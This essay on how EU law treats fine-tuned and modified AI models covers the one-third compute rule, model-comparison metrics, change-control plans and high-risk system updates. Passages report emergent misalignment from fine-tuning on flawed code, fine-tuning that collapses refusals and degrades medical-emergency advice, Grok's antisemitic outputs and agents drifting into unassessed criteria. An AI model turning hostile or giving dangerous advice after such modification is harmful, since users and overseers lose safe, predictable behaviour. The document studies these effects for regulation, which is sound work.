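The EU asks much less of companies that alter general-purpose AI models than of companies that modify vehicles. A company that turns a van into an ambulance must get approval for whatever it adds. By contrast, under the European Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the change is large enough to effectively create a new model. The Commission judges this mainly by the amount of computation involved, which is easy to estimate but a poor guide to how the model's behaviour has changed.

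### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but the Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality (the range of tasks it can perform), capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The indicator of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

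The threshold is a fraction because the same training data requires more computation on a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a company could become a provider by training a large model on data that would keep it well below the limit if it used a small model. The Commission expects anyone who exceeds the one-third threshold to have used a lot of new data. If the original model was among the most advanced, the Commission also expects the risks to have changed in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It cites no experiments to support the figure. It accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

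If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other models. The Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.

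A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content also cover only the data it used for the modification. Some openly released models are exempt from part of these duties. The burden is much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

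The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If Alibaba retrained Qwen with half of the original computation, it would legally still be the same model, but AI Singapore would become a provider by doing the same. It can be unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, because the developer may keep the weights and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor.

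The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown gives 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since Orrick was already writing about the guidelines in August 2025. The Commission plans to revise them when experience requires it, so a company close to the threshold should check for a newer text.

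The guidelines also leave room for judgement, because the one-third threshold is only an indication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. A company that had made a small but dangerous change could cite the FAQ to argue that it was not a provider, and the Commission could respond with the broader test in the guidelines.

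### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens used in training. For each token, the model makes a prediction, and the training software then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. Together these steps take about six operations per parameter.

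Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, or very roughly 75 million English words:

- **Original training:** 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- **Threshold:** 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- **Fine-tuning:** 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The company is at one 50,000th of the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, which cancels out, so in a case like this the rule compares only two amounts of text. The company would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

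Few organisations that adapt models have close to that much text. AI Singapore used 200 billion tokens to adapt Gemma 2, which would cross the threshold only if Google had trained the original on fewer than 600 billion. The Commission's annex gives token counts for six language models, all with under 4 billion parameters, and the lowest is 3.3 trillion.

The fallback can be much stricter. If Meta had kept its training details secret and nobody could estimate them, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. So when a developer discloses less, the rule can cover more of the people who adapt its model.

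The result also depends on which computation counts. For a model without systemic risk, the total includes only operations that directly contribute to changing its parameters. A company must count more when it works out whether its model has passed 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If it generated 100 private training examples and kept the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. But it need not count the computation used to train a larger model that its own model learned to imitate, so AI Singapore could leave out Alibaba's training of a larger Qwen model when it distilled that model into a smaller one. Estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so two honest companies close to the threshold could reach different answers.

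Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether successive changes add up. Suppose a company makes four changes over two years, each using 10% of the original computation. None reaches the one-third threshold, but together they total 40%. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. It also finds it unclear who must update the documentation after a change below the threshold. The task seems to stay with the original provider, which may never hear of the change because the Act does not oblige the modifier to report it.

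### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the rule is that a model's behaviour depends on what it learned in training, which the amount of computation doesn't measure. Training on a narrow task can unexpectedly make a model behave badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of flawed computer code. About 20% of the model's answers to selected questions unrelated to programming were then harmful or hostile, compared with none of the original model's.

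In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) studied a change that could directly endanger users. They described 93 urgent medical situations to several models and counted how often the replies recommended immediate medical help. They then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice and repeated the test. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on harmless material.

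| Model | Original | After bad medical advice | After control training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 29.0% | 10.8% | 36.6% (correct medical advice) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 2.2% | 48.4% (creative writing) |

For Llama, the number fell from 43 of the 93 situations to two. The control copies did not show a similar fall, so the content of the training caused it rather than fine-tuning itself.

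The researchers counted replies by searching for phrases about urgent care, so they may have missed advice worded differently. But an AI judge also rated the smaller model's replies for safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.57 to 1.97 after the fine-tuning. The result is less surprising than emergent misalignment because the models were trained on the same behaviour that the researchers measured. It matters here because the fine-tuning took so little computation. A narrow set of medical advice almost certainly contains far fewer than 100 million tokens, so anyone who fine-tuned Llama this way would be even further below the threshold than the company in the worked example.

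Harmless training may also have side effects. When the researchers added that the problem was "probably something serious", the original Llama recommended urgent care significantly more often, but the copy trained on creative writing showed no significant increase. The test covered only 93 situations, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. If it is real, a company that sells a writing assistant would be unlikely to think of checking for it.

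In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogue 48 ways to adapt a model. They warn that the one-third rule may miss knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it runs. Both can change behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

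The rule still makes sense for deciding who has to document training data, because a company that used trillions of tokens has far more to document than one that used a few thousand examples. But an authority cannot use it to decide whether an old test result still holds. An authority that had approved Llama's handling of medical emergencies could not assume that the approval also applied to a fine-tuned version just because the fine-tuning was small. It would have to describe the 93 situations to the new version as well.

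### Comparing the two models directly

An authority could instead measure how much the modified model differs from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to do this. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but does not represent the Commission's position. It does not set a threshold, because Pacchiardi and colleagues consider that mainly a policy choice.

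Their preferred method starts with a capability profile, a list of scores for a few broad abilities. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's four scores from 70, 60, 80 and 50 to 72, 61, 74 and 50. The L1 distance adds the changes regardless of direction, which gives 2 + 1 + 6 + 0 = 9. The maximum distance is the largest change, 6.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour L1 because it covers every ability and successive changes add up. If one modifier raises one ability score by 5 and another modifier raises a different one by 5, the L1 distance from the original is 10, while the maximum distance is still 5. L1 would therefore handle the repeated small changes that Orrick describes better, as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones.

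Two models with identical profiles can still give different answers to individual questions. The study's other direct method, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), measures how often the models agree on multiple-choice questions, beyond what one would expect by chance:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Here, c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products for all the options. They then take the average over all questions. The other quantity, c_exp, is the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

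c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × m

The symbols p̄₁ and p̄₂ stand for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. The last term, m, is the average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1), the chance that two wrong answers coincide.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. If testers can see only the models' choices, they give each chosen option a probability of 1. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on about 65% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.653). CAPA is then (0.9 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

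Capability profiles are better at detecting a broad improvement or decline. CAPA can detect a narrow change, but only if the questions cover it. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform.

Both methods can miss the kind of change that matters most for a behaviour standard. In this invented example, a company fine-tunes a chatbot so that it turns fewer customers away:

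| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language score | 82 | 82 |
| Reasoning score | 74 | 73 |
| Mathematics score | 66 | 67 |
| Planning score | 58 | 58 |
| Fraud requests refused, out of 500 | 480 | 200 |

The L1 distance between the two capability profiles is 2 and the maximum distance is 1, so the two would count as the same model under any sensible threshold. CAPA could also be close to 1, because multiple-choice questions about history or physics give the chatbot nothing to refuse. Yet the chatbot's refusal rate has dropped from 96% to 40%, far below a legal minimum of 95%.

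Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work. The maximum distance might suit such a profile better than the L1 distance. If an authority measured 28 behaviours and each rate changed by 2 percentage points, the L1 distance would be 56, the same as if only fraud refusals had changed, falling from 96% to 40%. The maximum distance would be 2 in the first case and 56 in the second.

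Ciaperoni and colleagues use a simpler definition that fits behaviour standards well. They choose one measurable behaviour and a limit in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and call any larger change a behavioural shift. The smaller model's fall of about 18 points in urgent-care recommendations is a shift under this definition. They propose that developers record such results in a "transition report", with the test questions, the control results and whatever remains unknown. A foreign authority could use the report to repeat the comparison, but would learn nothing about behaviours the developer had not measured.

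Testing both models takes time, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indirect measures, such as the modification's cost, the computation it used, the amount and variety of its data, or the number of parameters it changed. Regulators would first need experiments to find out whether such a measure predicts changes in the models. For compression, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, they could compress several models to different degrees and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. If the degree of compression predicted that change well, regulators could limit how much a model may be compressed. A limit on computation would be useless here because compression involves no further training.

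A single measure is unlikely to work for every modification, because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, and some fine-tuning methods achieve the same effect with less computation than others. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

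Direct tests may be affordable even for small companies. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found that a full audit of fine-tuning procedures like those it studied takes minutes to hours of computing time, so access to the model is a bigger obstacle than cost. It also warns that a test of one fine-tuned model does not describe the next version made with the same procedure, so a company that retrains its chatbot every month could not rely on the previous month's result.

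### Judging the type of change

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third rule but add a second way to become a provider. They wrote about the consultation draft of April 2025, which used the same fraction. They considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise. This would fit the AI Act's focus on risk, but they concluded that many small companies could not carry out the tests.

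Their compromise is "consequence scanning", which they take from a method that engineers use to anticipate product failures. The modifier considers what could go wrong, and how serious and likely it would be. If this reveals a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider, however little computation it used. To show why this is needed, they imagine an organisation that fine-tunes one of the most advanced models on hate speech. Unless that organisation counts as a provider, nobody has to assess the resulting risks, because the original developer did not make the change.

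Hacker and Holweg also sort the common types of modification by how much they usually matter:

| Usually insubstantial | Usually substantial |
|---|---|
| New system prompt | Fine-tuning that moves the model into a different field |
| Documents for the model to consult | Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings |
| Light fine-tuning | Changes to the parameters that disable refusals |

These are starting points, and the scan can lead to a different result. An ordinary company archive is a harmless source of documents, but the files of a nuclear oversight agency may not be. A system prompt that tells the model to produce hate speech could make the person who wrote it a provider. This is hard to reconcile with the definition proposed by Sun and colleagues, under which prompts and document collections are not part of the model. Hacker and Holweg partly agree, and would treat someone who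 adds a document collection as a provider only if the collection could contribute to a catastrophe. They put distillation in a separate category because it generally creates an entirely new model.

The one-third rule, capability profiles and this proposal can give different answers about the same change to a model like Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change | One-third rule | Capability profile | Hacker and Holweg |
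|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 6 trillion more tokens | New provider | Depends on the scores | New provider |
| Light fine-tuning after which refusals collapse | No new provider | Same model | New provider if the scan reveals the risk |
| Compression | No new provider | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scan |
| System prompt that orders hate speech | No new provider | Same model | Possibly a new provider |

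Consequence scanning would probably have worked in the medical experiment, since anyone who looked at the training data would have seen dangerous advice. It would have been much less useful for GPT-4o, because hardly anyone expected training on flawed code to produce hostile answers about other subjects. Modifiers can scan only for consequences they can imagine, so they would also need to run at least some tests on unrelated topics.

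The category for reinforcement learning could also discourage useful work. AI Singapore advises developers to add their own safety training to its model, and reinforcement learning from human ratings is a common way to do this. Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, a developer that followed this advice would become a provider unless it could show that the risks had not grown, while one that left the model as it was would not have to show anything.

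Hacker and Holweg argue that a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by December 2026. A manufacturer may have to pay when a defective product kills or injures someone, or damages consumers' property or data.

One proposal for establishing who caused harm is to keep a copy of the original model. If the modified version produces the harmful reply in tests and the original does not, the modifier would be responsible. This resembles the EPA's practice of comparing a truck with its certified configuration, and it would be easier with AI because an archived model does not wear out.

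### Computation in other laws

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another continues the training with 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above California's limit, but the EU's one-third rule does not make the second company a provider, because it used only 22% as much computation as the first.

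A cumulative count makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting one large training run between several companies. The Commission's consultation draft had a similar safeguard. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined total past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. The final guidelines omit this rule from the test for modifiers.

However, a cumulative count is no better at detecting small changes with large effects. Fine-tuning on the bad medical advice would add little to Llama's total of 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is less than a hundredth of the Californian limit.

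Legislators use computation because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that this approach rests on three problematic assumptions: that developers can measure or report computation reliably, that the threshold separates high-risk models from others, and that it will remain useful as the technology advances. The paper also finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

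*Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing thresholds exclude the computation a model uses to answer questions. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each one, without adding to the training total. The paper cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach advanced capabilities below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing models.

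Better training methods could further weaken the link between computation and capability. Hacker and Holweg warn that progress in distillation and reinforcement learning may soon make high thresholds obsolete, citing the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They suggest treating a model distilled from one above a threshold as also above it, unless there is evidence to the contrary. California's definition has no such provision, so a very capable distilled model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could fall outside it.

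Wrong estimates are also a problem for the one-third rule. A modifier that overestimates the computation used to train the original model will overestimate how much it can add before it becomes a provider.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would then no longer be automatically presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission could still designate them individually, but it would first have to assess their capabilities or impact, and a compute threshold is attractive largely because it avoids that work.

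## When local customisation or an update requires a new assessment

Most companies that adapt an AI product only write new instructions, add a language, connect a database or adjust a filter. These changes involve no model training, so they don't count towards the one-third rule for general-purpose models. The AI Act has a broader test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It covers any change to the system, so one new sentence in the instructions can in principle have the same legal effect as retraining the model.

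### The AI Act's tests

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

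A substantially modified system legally counts as a new one and needs its own conformity assessment, but the provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, points to the Commission's general guide to product rules. Under that guide, companies need not repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. A vendor that added Polish to a recruitment tool would have to test it in Polish, but could probably reuse its evidence on how the tool keeps logs.

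Article 25(1) determines who has to do this work. A customer, importer or other company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

If the Singapore estate agency offered its housing assistant in Europe, it could rewrite the prompt every day without a conformity assessment, because answering questions about flats is not a high-risk use. But if the agency used the assistant to judge whether customers were creditworthy, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only the prompt.

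The original provider must then give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. Article 3(23) similarly excludes ordinary updates, because its definition of substantial modification covers only changes the provider did not foresee or plan.

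The EU has postponed these rules along with the rest of its high-risk regime. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch systems before the deadline and then change them as little as possible.

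The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification but had apparently not published them by early December 2026. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the resulting duties will follow. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still developing the remaining guidelines.

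### One recruitment tool and four disputed changes

CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates.

This case is fairly clear. The Act lists promotion decisions as a separate high-risk use, and the vendor never tested the tool on such data. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. CERRE then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify.

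In one variant, the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, from cashiers to lawyers, without changing the tool's data or functions. The purpose is still recruitment, and it is unclear whether broadening a purpose within a single listed use makes it a new purpose. The answer should probably depend on what the vendor wrote in its assessment. If the vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level shop jobs, it has no evidence that the tool can rank lawyers.

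Suppose an HR department regularly retrains its hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications. This is a routine update if the vendor planned for it and set limits on the results. But the tool's performance may shift between demographic groups even if its overall accuracy stays the same. If the first assessment set no limit on such shifts, the vendor and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether the tool still complies.

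Routine retraining can also fail. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* tested 36 ways of fine-tuning software to detect made-up answers, with 59 training runs for each. In one setup, most runs produced a detector that scored about 97%, but about one in five missed the required level, and several did little better than guessing. The runs differed only in a random starting number. If a recruitment tool had the same failure rate and the retailer retrained it every three months, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Someone would have to test every new version to notice a failure.

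The third variant involves no training. The HR department uses the vendor's own controls to change the weight of each criterion and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor built the controls, so it must have foreseen some adjustment. But five criteria with whole-number weights from 0 to 10 allow 161,051 combinations, and nobody will have tested them all. A heavy weight on unbroken employment, for example, could disadvantage women who took maternity leave. The vendor could avoid much of the dispute by limiting the controls to a range it has tested.

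Finally, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The vendor remains the provider because the retailer did not make the change. It is disputed whether the first assessment can cover a model that did not exist at the time. The vendor might also argue that a more accurate tool needs no new assessment. CERRE calls the definition in Article 3(23) "direction-neutral", meaning it can include improvements, whereas the test in the Commission's general product guide is whether a change creates new hazards or increases risk.

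An inspector has good reason to want new tests after a model is replaced, because the old instructions may work differently with the new model. In Kouremetis's study, for example, instructions not to cheat backfired with some models.

Vendors often try a new version on a small share of users first. For a high-risk tool, an authority might treat such a trial as the release of a modified system. The Act separately allows tests in real conditions, but it requires a test plan, registration and the consent of the people involved. A vendor that quietly sent 1% of applications to a new version would meet none of these requirements.

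If the vendor makes its first assessment broad, testing the tool for every kind of job and planning for retraining, its customers can change more without becoming providers. A narrow assessment costs the vendor less but leaves more of the work to customers.

CERRE wants the guidelines to exempt routine updates from new assessments, because companies might otherwise put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. But small changes can add up. If an authority allowed each monthly update to lower accuracy for one group by up to one percentage point, accuracy for that group could fall by 12 points in a year without any update breaking the limit. CERRE suggests that authorities consider periodic reviews of accumulated changes, though these would add to companies' costs. A simpler safeguard would be to compare every update with the version first assessed instead of with the previous update.

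### When a permitted update harms another system

CERRE's second case is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to decide how readily to alert staff if a patient deteriorates on the ward. System D helps allocate beds, based partly on System C's results.

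The vendor of System A retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested.

Suppose an 80-year-old patient used to receive a risk score of 12%, and the hospital treats anyone above 10% as high-risk. After the update, the score is a more accurate 8%. System C now classes the patient as low-risk and alerts a nurse at a heart rate of 125 instead of 110. Its vendor chose these limits when the low-risk group contained fewer frail people, so the alert may come too late. The update has therefore made the patient less safe, even though it improved System A and did not change System C.

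It is unclear who should have prevented this. The vendor of System A followed its plan, the vendor of System C may never have heard of the update, and the hospital may lack the data to notice the problem. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps determine whether a combination of systems is high-risk, but not which of the four vendors, if any, must carry out a new assessment.

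The hospital could run records of past operations through all four systems before it accepts an update. It could then count how many deteriorating patients System C would have caught in time with the old scores and with the new ones. Carmakers already have to make a similar check before a software update.

Doctors also need to know about changes that the law permits. An anaesthetist who has learned to treat a score of 8% as reassuring may not realise that some patients who used to score 12% now score 8%. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that the AI Act is too coarse to solve this problem, since many changes that require no new assessment still affect how far users should rely on a system. It proposes announcing only updates that pass a threshold agreed in advance, because announcing every update would overwhelm staff.

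### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a manufacturer's future changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, all within the device's intended use.
2. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It also sets acceptance criteria, the results that a new version must achieve.
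3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. The manufacturer makes a change and tests the new version. If the version meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.
6. If the version fails, the manufacturer does not release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

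The manufacturer also has to monitor the device in use and control its quality, as Ferrario and Hatherley note.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and plans to retrain it every year. Its plan requires each new version to detect at least 92% of strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. The detection rate also can't fall by more than two percentage points in any age group. One year the overall detection rate rises from 93% to 94%, but the rate for patients over 80 falls from 93% to 89%. The new version therefore fails, so the company has to keep the old one.

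These criteria apply to one version at a time. A regulator might also want to know how often the retraining procedure fails, and *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes that developers report this. It surveyed the descriptions of 300 popular fine-tuned models, and none gave a failure rate. A developer can estimate the rate by repeating the training. If the procedure failed 5% of the time, the probability of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. After 59 straight successes, the developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. The result applies only to that procedure and data, so a hospital that trained on its own patients' records would have to repeat the runs to estimate its own rate.

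A recruitment vendor in the EU could write a similar plan, and under Articles 3(23) and 43(4) the changes it covers could avoid a new assessment. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas most recruitment vendors in the EU will assess their own systems. A vendor could write a plan broad enough to cover almost any change, and no authority would see the plan unless it later inspected the company.

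### Settings for each country

A change plan could also cover a company's settings for different countries. FDA guidance already allows for changes at a particular hospital as well as changes to every device. A chatbot provider could similarly ask for approval of one product with several national versions, provided each version passed the tests in the plan.

Some settings suit this approach much better than others:

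| Local change | Could a plan cover it? | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis line number or reminder interval | Yes, as a fixed list of options | Software confirms the right setting for the country |
| Strictness of a filter | Yes, within a tested range | Harmful and harmless requests at several levels |
| New instructions | Yes, for minor changes to an approved text | The full behaviour test, with the exact instructions |
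| New language | Only if the plan names the language and its test | The full behaviour test, with graders who speak the language |
| Local documents | Partly, if the plan limits the sources | Errors, outdated rules and hidden instructions |
| New tool, such as email | Only for named tools with limited permissions | What the system does with the tool, as well as what it writes |
| Different underlying model | Rarely | Everything |

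A chatbot needs a separate test in each language because it can behave less safely in one than in another, as the joint government exercises showed. An acceptance test in English would not detect this.

Instructions can also have a large effect on behaviour. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update that added new instructions but was separate from the underlying language model. xAI said one of these instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A test of the model alone could not have detected the problem. This is only one case, but it suggests that a plan should require a test before treating a change of tone as harmless.

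Testing every combination would be expensive. A chatbot with ten languages, four sets of instructions, three filter levels and two sets of tools has 10 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 240 versions. If a laboratory asked each version 500 questions, it would have to grade 120,000 replies. Authorities that approve headlamps avoid this problem by testing the version likely to perform worst. The worst version of a chatbot may be hard to predict, so a laboratory could first run a short test on all 240, then a full test on the weakest and a few others chosen at random.

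An authority would also need to decide when two national versions count as the same system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* finds no test for this in the AI Act. It proposes that two systems are the same if they have the same function, the same requirements and the same level of performance on them. In its example, two border-control systems that recognise faces equally well but at different speeds are the same system unless speed is one of the requirements.

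For a chatbot, the list could include refusing fraud requests and disclosing that it is a machine, but not its tone or knowledge of local property law. The authority would still need to allow for small differences in scores, since two tests of the same chatbot rarely produce identical results.

Other countries would not have to accept a plan approved elsewhere. The approval would help in a second country only if both had agreed on the tests, and the second country might still want to examine the settings for its own market. Automated cars raise the same difficulty because traffic rules differ between countries.

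### Systems that change without an update

A change plan covers changes that someone decides to make. Some AI agents store memories of earlier tasks and adjust to feedback, so their behaviour may change without any such decision. For example, a recruitment agent might begin to rank applicants with long commutes lower because managers often reject them. The agent would then be applying a criterion that the vendor never assessed, even though nobody had retrained the model or edited the instructions.

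*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers list the data an agent handles, the systems it connects to, the people it affects and every action it can take outside its own software. It also recommends that the agent's memory be limited, open to audit and erasable. A provider could then reset the memory of the recruitment agent and compare its rankings before and after.

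People's use of a system can also change gradually. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some later ask it to compare candidates. At some point this may become a high-risk use, and the company may become a provider even though no one decided to build a recruitment tool. A low threshold for this change would turn many ordinary employers into providers, while a high one would let companies use a general chatbot for work that requires an assessed product.

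### Choosing the change with fewer legal duties

If the law treats two techniques differently, companies may choose the one with fewer duties even when the results are the same. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect some companies to steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can argue they have not substantially modified the system. They cite estimates of up to €400,000 for making some AI systems comply with the EU AI Act, so the savings could be considerable. They base this prediction partly on how companies have responded to other laws, and acknowledge that there was still little documented evidence of such behaviour under the AI Act.

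Suppose the retailer wants its recruitment tool to favour applicants who live near the shop. It could fine-tune the model on past hires who lived nearby, add an instruction, give the postcode more weight or filter out distant addresses. All four methods could exclude the same people. If only fine-tuning required a new assessment, the retailer could avoid one by choosing another method.

Article 3(23) addresses this worry well because its definition depends on the effect of a change rather than the technique. CERRE includes revised prompts, filters and human oversight among the changes that guidelines should cover. On this reading, the retailer gains nothing by writing an instruction instead of fine-tuning. But Yew and colleagues cite criticism that the standard is not "measurable and discernible", so a company could still argue that its prompt was a minor adjustment. The courts have not yet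 decided how broadly the definition applies.

A law that pushed companies towards prompts might also be useful, as long as it still required them to test the result, because prompts are easier to inspect and reverse. An inspector can read an instruction that favours nearby applicants, but cannot find the same preference by looking at billions of parameters. The retailer can also delete the instruction in seconds.

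Vendors can reduce their duties by defining a product's purpose so narrowly that any customer who uses it for something else becomes the provider. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines would limit this. For example, a vendor could not avoid responsibility by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertising showed the product sorting CVs.

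Yew and colleagues recommend clearer technical standards and risk assessments by independent third parties. For the recruitment tool, an assessor could run the same 1,000 past applications through the old and new versions and compare the shortlists. If the new version rejected far more applicants from one part of the city, the retailer would have to explain why. This would apply whether the retailer had fine-tuned the model or added a single sentence to the prompt.

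## Who answers for open-weight and imported models

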